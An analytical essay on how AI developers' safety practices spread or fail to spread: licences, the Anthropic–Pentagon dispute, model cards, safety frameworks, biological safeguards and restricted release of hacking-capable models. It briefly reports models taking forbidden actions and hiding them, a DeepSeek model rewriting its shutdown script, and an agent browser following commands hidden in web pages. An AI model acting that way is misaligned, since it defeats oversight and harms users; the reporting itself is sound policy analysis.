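The wording of a usage policy can spread without any change in the product. xAI's rule against pornographic depictions was already in force when Grok posted millions of sexualised images of women in the winter of 2025–26.

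### Licences for downloadable models

A developer that releases weights can't stop misuse by closing accounts, but it can license the weights on certain conditions. Klyman found that open-weight developers with usage rules banned 24.5 uses on average, slightly more than the 20 banned by closed developers. One possible reason is that a developer gives up little by adding a rule it can't enforce. Another is that many open-weight developers reuse a standard licence with a long list of bans.

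Stable Diffusion's original licence came from this family. Its model card stated that the licence was based on the one for BLOOM, a language model that the research coalition BigScience had released a few weeks earlier. BigScience had not been the first to release an image generator, so the licence came from a group that specialised in licensing rather than from the first deployer. The licence also required anyone who distributed an altered copy to pass on the same restrictions.

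Meta wrote its own licence for Llama 2 in 2023. By the time of Klyman's study, more than 3,000 models on Hugging Face used it. Many were presumably modified copies of Llama 2, whose makers had to keep the licence's terms, so the number is weak evidence that the makers agreed with those terms.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, a short, standard software licence with no restrictions on use. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, the licence for GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, keeps nearly all of the MIT text but adds a condition for large hosting businesses. The condition applies to companies that let others run or fine-tune the model with substantial control over it, if they and their affiliates have more than $10 billion in revenue over any 12 months. These companies must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use.

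| Model | Uses the licence forbids | Who needs the developer's approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion (2022) | A list including harassment, harm to minors and medical advice | Nobody |
| Llama 2 (2023) | A longer list including weapons and critical infrastructure | Companies with over 700 million monthly users |
| GLM-5.2 (2026) | None | Nobody |
| GLM-5.3 (2026) | None | Model-hosting businesses with over $10 billion in revenue |

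Z.ai's condition could do some good, because a large cloud company can monitor its customers, while nobody can monitor a hobbyist running the model on a laptop. It is also easier to enforce than a ban on misuse, since there are few companies of that size and they advertise the models they offer. However, Z.ai alone decides what the review covers, so it could use the review for commercial advantage. The condition doesn't apply to smaller hosts or people who run the model themselves, and it exempts finished products with the model built in. GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version under the plain MIT licence, had about 441,000 downloads by 2 September, compared with 94,000 for the main model. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, later showed about 410,000 downloads of the main model in a month and 37 compressed versions.

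Z.ai's condition is similar in form to earlier ones. Meta based its threshold on user numbers in 2023, and Alibaba required companies with more than 100 million users to get permission to use its Qwen-VL model. Those clauses mainly restrained large competitors. If Z.ai borrowed the idea, it adapted a commercial restriction for a security purpose.

Other developers have removed use restrictions from their licences. DeepSeek's early licence listed such restrictions, but the company released R1 under the MIT licence in January 2025. When OpenAI released gpt-oss that August, it chose another permissive licence and asked users, in a brief policy, to obey the law. It did not carry over to this open-weight model the detailed rules it had written for its hosted models since 2020.

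### Enforcement

Developers enforce the rules on hosted models, but outsiders can rarely judge how consistently. Klyman cites transparency reports in which 10 of 14 developers gave some general information about enforcement and 8 said whether users could appeal. Google disclosed that it had taken no action under its policy for generative AI. Stability AI says it may warn users or suspend their accounts, and offers an appeal form. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen credentials to make harmful images through its hosted OpenAI models.

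There seems to be no public case of a developer suing someone for a use that an open-weight licence forbids. One obstacle is that these licences are mostly copyright licences, and it is unclear whether copyright protects model weights at all. If it doesn't, a person who got the weights from a third party and never agreed to the terms may owe the developer nothing. Klyman also cites an argument that developers can't sue people further down the chain under the standard licences.

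In November 2024, news outlets reported that researchers linked to China's army had built a military tool on an early version of Meta's Llama model. Meta said its rules forbade this, but it had no way to take the model back. Within days, Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama, although its published rules had barred them from using it for military work too.

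A licence can still change behaviour without a lawsuit. Klyman expects most companies to comply because their lawyers dislike risk, and most individuals because they have no interest in the forbidden uses. Such compliance improves the use-weighted measure a little but not the weakest-follower measure, since anyone who wants a model without usage rules can download GLM-5.2.

Strict enforcement would also hinder some legitimate uses. Llama 2's ban on operating heavy machinery could apply to a robotics company that uses the model to turn speech into commands. Rules against discussing illegal drugs can obstruct organisations that try to make drug use safer.

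### Anthropic's two limits on military use

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the best test of whether rivals will copy a usage rule that costs a great deal. Anthropic says it was the first leading AI developer to put its models on the US government's classified networks. Its rules for that work were therefore the defaults set by the first deployer, and OpenAI, Google and xAI were the likely followers.

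*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's rules for military users were looser than its commercial ones and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning the use of weapons that can kill without a human decision.

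Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically, and it could not directly see what the Pentagon did with the model. The military version included monitoring software, but the software could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the risk scores it recorded. Although Claude was a closed model, Anthropic had little more control over this use than Meta had over a downloaded copy of Llama.

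In autumn 2025, while discussing a new military platform with Anthropic, the Pentagon told the company to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law does not address. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

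The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over who should decide how the military could use Anthropic's AI. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in two uses that Anthropic prohibited: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to WFMD, a Maryland radio station. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, argued that the military faces uncertainty in its operations if a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

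This is a serious argument, because elected governments, not companies, are supposed to direct armies. But a supplier can normally refuse a contract, and Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude a vendor from government work, or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. He was thus threatening to treat Claude either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

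According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the only earlier publicly reported use of these powers was against a Swiss cybersecurity company with reported Russian ties.

### Two designations, two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to fight in two courts, which reached opposite results.

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had no real evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its models. She struck down one designation and blocked the wider bans.

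The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts that in April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation, weighing what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with the military during a conflict. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought it reasonable to fear that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause a military operation to fail.

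The facts in the San Francisco case don't support that fear well. A contractual limit can't shut a model down, and the government conceded in that case that Claude was technically no riskier than other AI models. A trained refusal could interrupt an operation, but so could one in a rival's model.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, Anthropic remains designated a supply-chain risk. Under the designation, the Pentagon has ended its contracts with Anthropic and forbidden other contractors to use the company on Pentagon work, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon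 to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

### What the rivals accepted

At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. He was bargaining, so his claim is weaker evidence of what those companies thought than their contracts are.

xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work that same month. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the ban on Anthropic. It also allowed all lawful purposes, but OpenAI said it ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. The published wording barred autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy already required human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a sentence against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. Google reportedly signed in April for any lawful government purpose. Its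 contract was said to describe domestic mass surveillance, and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, as unintended uses, while giving Google no veto over lawful operations.

Anthropic appears to have influenced OpenAI and Google, because both companies' contracts singled out the same two uses during or soon after a public fight about them. Employees probably helped, since hundreds at the two companies had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's limits. Amodei expects this kind of staff pressure to drive a race to the top. However, OpenAI described the limits as its own long-standing principles, and Pentagon policy already dealt with human judgement in the use of force.

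The followers did not copy the term that caused the dispute, which was Anthropic's demand that its limits apply even to uses the government considered lawful. OpenAI's written limit on weapons restrains the Pentagon less, because it depends on law and Pentagon policy, and the Pentagon can change its own policy. However, OpenAI kept some technical control by running the models in the cloud with its own safeguards, which might catch violations that Anthropic's contract could not.

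Rivals could see that a stricter rule can be expensive. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, many times the value of its Pentagon agreement. It gained some public support, and Claude briefly became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, but that would be little compensation for a company that depends on government contracts. Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

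A final court victory for Anthropic would remove the punishment but not the commercial disadvantage. Judge Lin wrote that the Pentagon may choose any AI vendor it likes. If every capable developer had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them or do without the best models. Because each company could win the work by demanding fewer limits, Anthropic's refusal mostly changed which company supplied the Pentagon.

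## Model cards, system cards and safety frameworks

Anthropic's limits on military use cost it a great deal of business, and rivals copied them only in part. Publishing information about a model costs much less, and most large American developers now publish something about the tests and risks of their main models. Many also publish a safety framework, which is a plan for what the company will do when a model reaches a dangerous capability. People who believe in the race to the top often cite these frameworks as their best example.

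### From two pages to sixty

Researchers, most of them at Google, introduced model cards before there were chat assistants to document. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that anyone who releases a trained model should publish one or two pages about it. The researchers were mainly worried about bias. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had discovered that commercial face-recognition systems failed to detect her face, and the documentation didn't warn users that this could happen.

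At a conference in January 2019, Mitchell and colleagues presented the idea of a model card, which would show how well a model worked for different groups of people. Their template had nine sections: model details, intended use, relevant factors (such as age or lighting), metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats. They filled it in for a program that detects smiles and another that detects toxic comments.

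OpenAI published short model cards for GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. In April 2022 it released a much longer risk document for DALL-E 2, which it said was inspired by model cards and system cards. A system card covers the whole product, including its filters and access rules. Meta had used the term "system card" two months earlier for an account of how Instagram ranks posts.

The GPT-4 system card of March 2023 was about 60 pages long and set the pattern for later ones. OpenAI described how more than 50 outside experts had tried to misuse the model, and how a non-profit had tested whether it could act on its own. But OpenAI kept the model's size and training data secret, citing competition and safety. Mitchell and colleagues had accepted that developers might not be able to share much about their training data, but had not expected them to leave the subject out entirely.

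Anthropic and Meta published model cards for Claude 2 and Llama 2 in July 2023, and both cited the Google researchers' paper. Google included a model card in its report on the first Gemini models that December. Anthropic switched to the name "system card" in February 2025. xAI published a card for Grok 4 in August 2025.

This is one of the few chains of influence in which followers cited their source, but they cited a research paper rather than the first company to market a chat assistant. OpenAI extended the card from bias to dangerous capabilities, and its rivals' later cards resemble GPT-4's far more than the smile detector's.

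Government pressure explains some of the adoption of these cards. On 21 July 2023, seven companies promised the White House they would report on the abilities, limits and safety tests of significant new models. Anthropic and Meta had published their cards a few days earlier, although they were probably negotiating the pledge by then. Google published its Gemini card after the pledge.

### Two cards from April 2026

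Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview is about 245 pages long. DeepSeek (2026) released its open-weight V4 models the same month with an eight-page card. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, listed the larger V4 model among three open-weight models with intelligence comparable to that of leading closed models.

DeepSeek's card describes V4's design and gives the larger version's size as 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active at a time. It also covers the licence, the intended uses and the kinds of training data. It does not mention safety tests, risks or limitations. The card covers three of the nine sections that Mitchell and colleagues proposed, or four if its remarks on privacy count as ethics.

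DeepSeek seems to have modelled the card on a documentation form that the European Union published in July 2025 to help developers comply with its AI Act, rather than on a card from a rival such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Headings such as "Technical means for model integration" and "Required hardware" match the form's, and phrases this specific are good evidence of copying.

Anthropic wrote about 90 pages on whether Mythos Preview behaves as intended, and 13 on chemical and biological weapons. It ran most of the weapons tests on a version of the model with the safeguards removed. In one trial, people with doctorates in biology used the model to plan a catastrophic attack, and experts judged whether the plans would work. Every plan had critical flaws, including those the model wrote by itself, but experts could construct largely feasible ones. Anthropic concluded that the model was good at combining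 published knowledge but poor at original scientific judgement.

Anthropic also reported that the model had occasionally taken clearly forbidden actions, and in even rarer cases seemed to hide them. It said staff had discovered mistakes late in the evaluation that could have led them to underestimate the model's abilities. It also said the model scored so highly on many of the objective tests that the company had to rely increasingly on judgement. Anthropic published a separate report on such risks, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the same day.

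However, few outsiders could check these results, because Anthropic gave access only to selected partners and testers. The card also has only a few paragraphs on training data, and its description of training doesn't include the model's size. Anyone can download V4 and test it, which partly makes up for what DeepSeek hasn't disclosed. But thorough testing for biological risks takes experts and money, and DeepSeek can more easily pay for it than most people who download its models.

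### Late and missing documents

Several companies released important models in 2025 without the documents that people had come to expect:

- OpenAI launched deep research, an agent that browses the web and writes reports, on 2 February and published its system card 23 days later.
- Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March and added a six-page model card about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking an international safety pledge.
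- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April with no system card.
- xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July and published its model card six weeks later.

Google said that its model was experimental, and OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 was not one of the most capable, or "frontier", models. These excuses suggest that both companies felt some obligation to publish. They also show how easily a company can avoid that obligation when it decides for itself which releases count.

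The obligation is much weaker in China. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models that nine Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. The researchers could match published safety results to only 31 of these models, and only nine of those had results by launch. They found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models.

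Counting every release equally makes the companies look worse, since a minor variant may not need its own tests. The reported figures also don't compare them with American companies. Still, nine models in nearly six years is very few for companies of this size.

Some Chinese companies may test their models and keep the results private. DIGITIMES reported that DeepSeek had completed an evaluation of severe risks without publishing details. Experts told the outlet that Chinese firms avoid publicity about risks because the authorities are watching for threats from AI and the firms fear losing the market's confidence. Sarah Sun, who runs a Singapore non-profit on AI governance, said that American companies publish risk assessments partly to help with fundraising. If she is right, a Chinese developer could admire Anthropic's reports and still have good reasons not to publish similar ones.

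Smaller developers often leave the difficult sections of the model card template empty. *MetaGAI* (2026) cites a large study of model cards in which the sections on evaluation and limitations were often missing or incomplete. A site that hosts models can include a card on every upload page, but someone still has to test the model to fill in the evaluation section.

### Scores for transparency

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best long-running measure of what developers disclose. Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities score developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether they disclose how much energy they used for training.

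| Edition | Developers | Where the information came from | Average score | Highest score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2023 | 10 | Public sources | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports that the developers submitted | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Reports from seven developers, public sources for six | 41 | 95 |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from the change in method. The researchers kept the same indicators but now asked companies for reports, and companies could earn points by revealing information they had never published. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators.

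The 2025 decline is harder to interpret. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) changed the indicators and added companies. According to the project's summary, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers also made several indicators harder to satisfy. Only 30% of the companies they contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% in 2024.

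Four of the 13 companies were new, and all scored badly, with DeepSeek at 32, Alibaba at 26, and xAI and Midjourney at 14 each. The nine companies in both editions averaged about 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025. That six-point fall is about a third of the fall in the overall average, and the tougher indicators could account for some of it. The largest declines were at Mistral (37 points), Meta (29) and OpenAI (14).

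The scores are also a poor guide to safety, because many indicators concern training data, labour and energy. Wan and colleagues found that companies usually disclose tests for dangerous capabilities, but often not in enough detail for others to repeat them.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which belong to the same industry safety group, all scored in the middle, far below IBM's 95. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. This fits Amodei's remark that nobody wants to look irresponsible, but also suggests that reputational pressure stops working once a company looks about as open as its peers.

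Agents are less well documented than the models they run on. An agent is a system that can carry out a multi-step task with little supervision, such as by operating a web browser. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers public information about 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Only four had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and there was no information about outside testing for 23.

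Most of these agents use a GPT, Claude or Gemini model that already has a card. But an agent can also click, buy and delete things, and testing the model in conversation may miss the dangers this creates. Perplexity's Comet browser, for example, acts with very little user involvement. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation specific to Comet, although security researchers had shown that it could follow commands hidden in the text of a web page.

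The companies that published the four agent cards also make the underlying models. Businesses that build agents on someone else's model get that model's refusals automatically, but few choose to test and document the finished product.

### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. In it, the company promised to apply stronger protections if tests showed that a model had reached a certain dangerous capability, and to pause if it could not provide those protections in time. Other developers followed over the next three years.

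| Developer | First framework | Months after Anthropic's | What had happened in between |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 3 | Britain had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 8 | OpenAI had published its framework, and the Seoul summit was four days away |
| Meta | February 2025 | 17 | Meta had promised a framework at Seoul |
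| xAI | August 2025, after a draft in February | 23 | xAI had promised a framework at Seoul |
| DeepSeek | December 2026 | 38 | The EU and Chinese researchers had published guidance |

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies each promised the British and South Korean governments to define the risks it considered intolerable, explain how it would test for them, and publish its plan before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below its own limits.

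The timing of the later frameworks strongly suggests that the pledge was their main cause. Meta published its framework a week before the Paris summit, and Amazon, Microsoft and xAI produced frameworks or drafts within days of the summit. Anthropic's example, set 17 months earlier, would not explain why four companies acted in the same fortnight.

Z.ai was the only Chinese company among the original 16 signatories. Staufer and colleagues looked at agents from five Chinese developers and found a published safety framework only for Z.ai's. One company is not much evidence, but all five could have read Anthropic's policy, so access to it alone wouldn't explain the difference.

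OpenAI's framework is the most likely to have been copied from Anthropic's, because it appeared only three months later. But a request from Britain may have prompted it instead, since the government had asked leading companies to publish their safety policies for a summit at Bletchley Park that November. A common adviser may also have played a part. The non-profit now called METR had developed the idea of a scaling policy, advised Anthropic on its version and tested GPT-4 for OpenAI.

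The companies' safety frameworks shared a structure of thresholds, tests and safeguards, but their wording offers little evidence of direct copying. Anthropic named its tiers AI Safety Levels, after the biosafety levels that laboratories use. OpenAI rated risks from low to critical, and Google DeepMind defined Critical Capability Levels.

Google DeepMind said it was following the emerging approach of "Responsible Capability Scaling". The term came from a list of recommended practices that the British government published five weeks after Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The similarity of the names suggests that Anthropic and METR influenced the government, which then influenced Google.

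According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), DeepSeek's 12-page policy also refers to an outside source, using categories of unacceptable risk from a framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control, nearly the same four risks that the EU's code of practice for AI developers singles out. Anthropic, which published the first safety framework, gave outside testers of Mythos Preview the EU's list, so it now partly follows a regulator's categories.

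Anthropic's framework probably influenced OpenAI's a good deal, and both companies and the British government probably had some influence on Google DeepMind's. From Meta onwards, companies adopted frameworks mostly because of government pressure. Anthropic still had an important indirect influence, because the Seoul promises have much the same structure as its policy, but publishing a framework to keep a promise to two governments is not an example of carry-over.

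### Different rules for the same danger

Some critics argue that companies have copied the form of a safety framework but left out much of the substance. A fair way to check is to compare their rules for a model that could help someone with only basic technical training make a known biological weapon.

| Framework | What triggers the rule | What the company must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Significant help to people with basic technical training | Make the product resist persistent misuse and protect the weights from most criminal groups |
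| OpenAI, April 2025 | Meaningful help to novices in creating known threats | Have an internal group review the safeguards before release, and strengthen security |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Significant help to a poorly resourced attacker who wants to cause mass casualties | Have an internal body approve a written argument that the model is safe enough to release |
| DeepSeek, December 2026 | Biological or chemical ability that matches or exceeds the strongest open-weight model's | Analyse the risks, reduce them and get an ethics committee's approval before releasing the weights |

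The three American frameworks describe roughly the same danger and require substantial work before release, but they use different baselines. OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic uses those of 2023. The later baseline makes a model's contribution look smaller, to the extent that tools improved between those years.

None of the three frameworks sets a numerical standard for how well the safeguards must work. Each company judges that for itself, so two companies could follow nearly identical rules and release products with very different protection. Anthropic has since made its rules less binding in version 3.0, dated February 2026.

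xAI did choose a number. It aimed for its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests about weapons. Outsiders can check such a target more easily than a promise of adequate safeguards, but xAI could meet it with a model that refuses ordinary requests and gives way to anyone who keeps trying. The framework also concentrated on catastrophic risks, so it did nothing to stop Grok from undressing people in photographs a few months later.

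DeepSeek's framework differs more fundamentally, because it grades a model against other models and not against a fixed level of danger. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes three tiers, which DeepSeek assigns separately for each of the four risks:

- L1 models are weaker than the strongest open-weight model in that area. DeepSeek may release their weights after its standard safety checks.
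- L2 models match or exceed the strongest open-weight model but remain behind the best closed ones. They need further analysis, protections and approval.
- L3 models match or exceed the best closed models. DeepSeek may release their weights only with documented evidence that the risk is well below its red lines.

If another company released an open-weight model that gave novices real help with a biological weapon, DeepSeek could classify a slightly weaker model as L1, even if that model would also help them. This has some logic, since an attacker could already download the stronger model, but it is close to the reasoning that Wallace and colleagues warned against when they tested gpt-oss.

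DeepSeek's policy addresses the apparent lack of testing without safeguards that Dombrowski and colleagues noticed in 2025. If the company plans to release a model's weights, it will now test that model without the filters that run on its own servers. ChinaTechNews reports that in a recent evaluation by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 40% of tests without those filters and 12% with them.

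As reported, however, DeepSeek's new tests remove only the external filters. People who download a model can also train away its refusals, as OpenAI did before it released gpt-oss. Unless DeepSeek does the same, it will underestimate what a determined user could get from the model.

Outsiders will have trouble judging how strictly DeepSeek applies the policy, because the company relies on expert judgement and has not promised to publish its full analysis for L3 models. Liu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the ethics committee includes members of management and of teams such as safety, law and product, and can invite outside experts when necessary. DeepSeek has promised to state in future model cards which risks it evaluated and why it decided to publish the model, which would fill the largest gap in the V4 card.

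### The biological protections of 2025

Anthropic first applied ASL-3, the third safety level in its framework, when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. It did so as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help novices with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The main protection was a set of classifiers that screened requests and answers. Anthropic had described the method that winter. Its researchers wrote rules about which content was harmful and which was harmless, had a language model generate many examples of each, and trained the classifiers on them. In a test with 10,000 artificial jailbreaks, 86% succeeded against an unprotected Claude model and 4.4% against the protected one. The classifiers raised the cost of running the model by about 24% and refused slightly more harmless requests. Anthropic reduced the cost in later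 versions.

ASL-3 also included rewards for people who reported ways around the protections, and more than 100 security measures against theft of the weights. One measure limited how fast data could leave the servers where the weights were stored, to give staff time to notice a theft.

Three rivals had similar protections within 13 weeks. OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent on 17 July, treated it as having High capability in biology, and used a two-stage monitor to check conversations for dangerous content. Google added protections to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on 1 August, after the model came close to one of the company's thresholds for weapons risks. xAI reported on 20 August that it was using filters against biological and chemical weapons requests. Wan and colleagues noted that several companies had said they needed such measures to make their models safe enough to release.

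OpenAI had begun earlier, so this was probably not just a quick response to Anthropic. When it released o3 and o4-mini in April, five weeks before Opus 4, OpenAI was already running a monitor for biological risks. In OpenAI's test, the monitor blocked 98.7% of conversations that experts had flagged as unsafe. The developers' models were also improving at about the same pace, so they were likely to approach similar thresholds within months of one another.

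The copying therefore probably happened earlier, when OpenAI and Google adopted frameworks that committed them to act once their models became dangerous enough. In 2025 they did act, and the resulting protections cost money and annoyed some biologists, which is the best evidence that the frameworks are not empty. xAI is more likely to have copied the others late, but it had also just signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice.

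The protections improve the use-weighted measure for dangerous biology, because a large share of people use products from these four companies. They do much less for the weakest follower, because anyone can run an open-weight model without classifiers. DeepSeek's policy could eventually help, because it now approves hosted services and downloadable weights separately. If a future model's weights are too dangerous to release, the company can offer the model only on its own servers, where it can run classifiers as its American rivals do.

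## Restricted release of cyber-capable models in 2026

A later developer can drop an access limit simply by letting more people use its model. In April 2026 Anthropic tightly restricted access to a model that was unusually good at hacking. Less than five months later the Chinese developer Z.ai released the weights of a model with similar skills, after briefly restricting access to it. Most of the steps in between have firm dates, so the case is fairly good evidence of how much of an access limit a later developer will copy and how long the original limit delays wider access to a capability.

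### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available. Its main concern was exploits, which are working attacks that take advantage of software flaws. Earlier models could find flaws but rarely exploit them. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6, released in February, turned flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into exploits only twice in several hundred attempts.

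*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) reports Anthropic's comparison of Mythos Preview with other models on two new academic tests. ExploitBench uses 41 since-repaired flaws in the software that runs web-page code in Chrome. It gives partial credit for 16 steps towards a complete exploit, and the highest level is roughly equivalent to taking control of a browser tab. Mythos Preview reached that level on 21 of the 41 flaws, and no other model reached it on any of them under the same conditions. The benchmark's developers checked Anthropic's results. On ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 within two hours, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6.

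Anthropic gave the model to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and several security companies among the partners. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model to find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. One of the first flaws Anthropic disclosed had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

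### How trusted access works

Glasswing is a strict form of trusted access, in which a developer gives a sensitive capability only to users it has vetted. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. The developer decides which tasks are too risky to offer everyone, such as writing exploits.
2. It gives ordinary customers a version with safeguards against those tasks, or withholds the model from them entirely.
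3. Defenders who need the capability apply, and show who they are and what work they do.
4. The developer gives approved applicants a version with fewer restrictions.
5. It watches for misuse and can withdraw access.

The fifth step is possible only with a closed model.

OpenAI had started its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026, two months before Glasswing. Individuals could verify their identity, and companies could apply for whole teams. OpenAI sold its GPT-5.5 model to the public and kept a more permissive version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for approved users. In late June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that OpenAI had just loosened the cyber version further, and that this version outperformed Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, on key benchmarks.

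By then Anthropic's arrangement looked much like OpenAI's. In May it had described a Cyber Verification Program, which let it block suspicious requests more aggressively without shutting out legitimate defenders. Mythos 5 was a version of Claude Fable 5 without the safeguards against hacking, and Anthropic offered it only to vetted organisations. The dates rule out Glasswing as the origin of OpenAI's programme. If either company copied the other, it is at least as likely to have been Anthropic, even though Anthropic was the first to deploy a model with this level of hacking ability.

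### The June order

In mid-June the US government imposed a much cruder limit, restricting Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to American citizens, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 (DeepLearning.AI, *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, 2026). Anthropic may have done so because an online service can't easily check every user's citizenship.

On 23 June the Trump administration was still debating how best to release the two models, Axios reported. The restriction on Fable 5 seems to have been short-lived. By mid-August Z.ai was publishing comparisons with it, and Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen described only Mythos 5 as limited to vetted organisations.

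The order doesn't show whether safety defaults carry over to later releases, because Anthropic did not choose it and its rivals could not choose to copy it. It gave foreign customers a reason to worry about relying on American models, since they could lose access overnight for reasons unrelated to their own conduct. One day after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which anyone could download and keep. Z.ai must have prepared the model long before, so the timing was luck, but it was excellent publicity for open weights.

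### From GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3

Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights on 16 June, ten weeks after the Glasswing announcement, without restricting access. CAISI judged the model's cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6. Anthropic had put Opus 4.6 on general sale, so Z.ai had no access limit to copy at that level of ability.

GLM-5.3 was a different matter. Z.ai announced it on 14 August, having trained the same underlying model further on longer and more varied tasks, including finding software flaws. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) reports that the model's score on ExploitBench more than doubled from 24.4%, which the company had not intended. Z.ai published these comparisons with Mythos 5:

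| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CyberGym (finding and confirming flaws) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (steps towards a full exploit) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, tasks completed in two hours | 105 | 181 |
| ExploitGym, tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 |

Z.ai adjusted the time limit for how fast each model produces text, as noze found in the footnotes, so the hours are not ordinary clock time. GLM-5.3 was about as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but clearly worse at exploiting them.

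Z.ai said it would hold the weights back for about two weeks while it finished its security assessments and strengthened the safeguards. Selected security partners would get the model first, in controlled settings. Only verified users would be able to use the most sensitive cyber functions, through a programme that Z.ai also called "trusted access". Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying the release of weights before.

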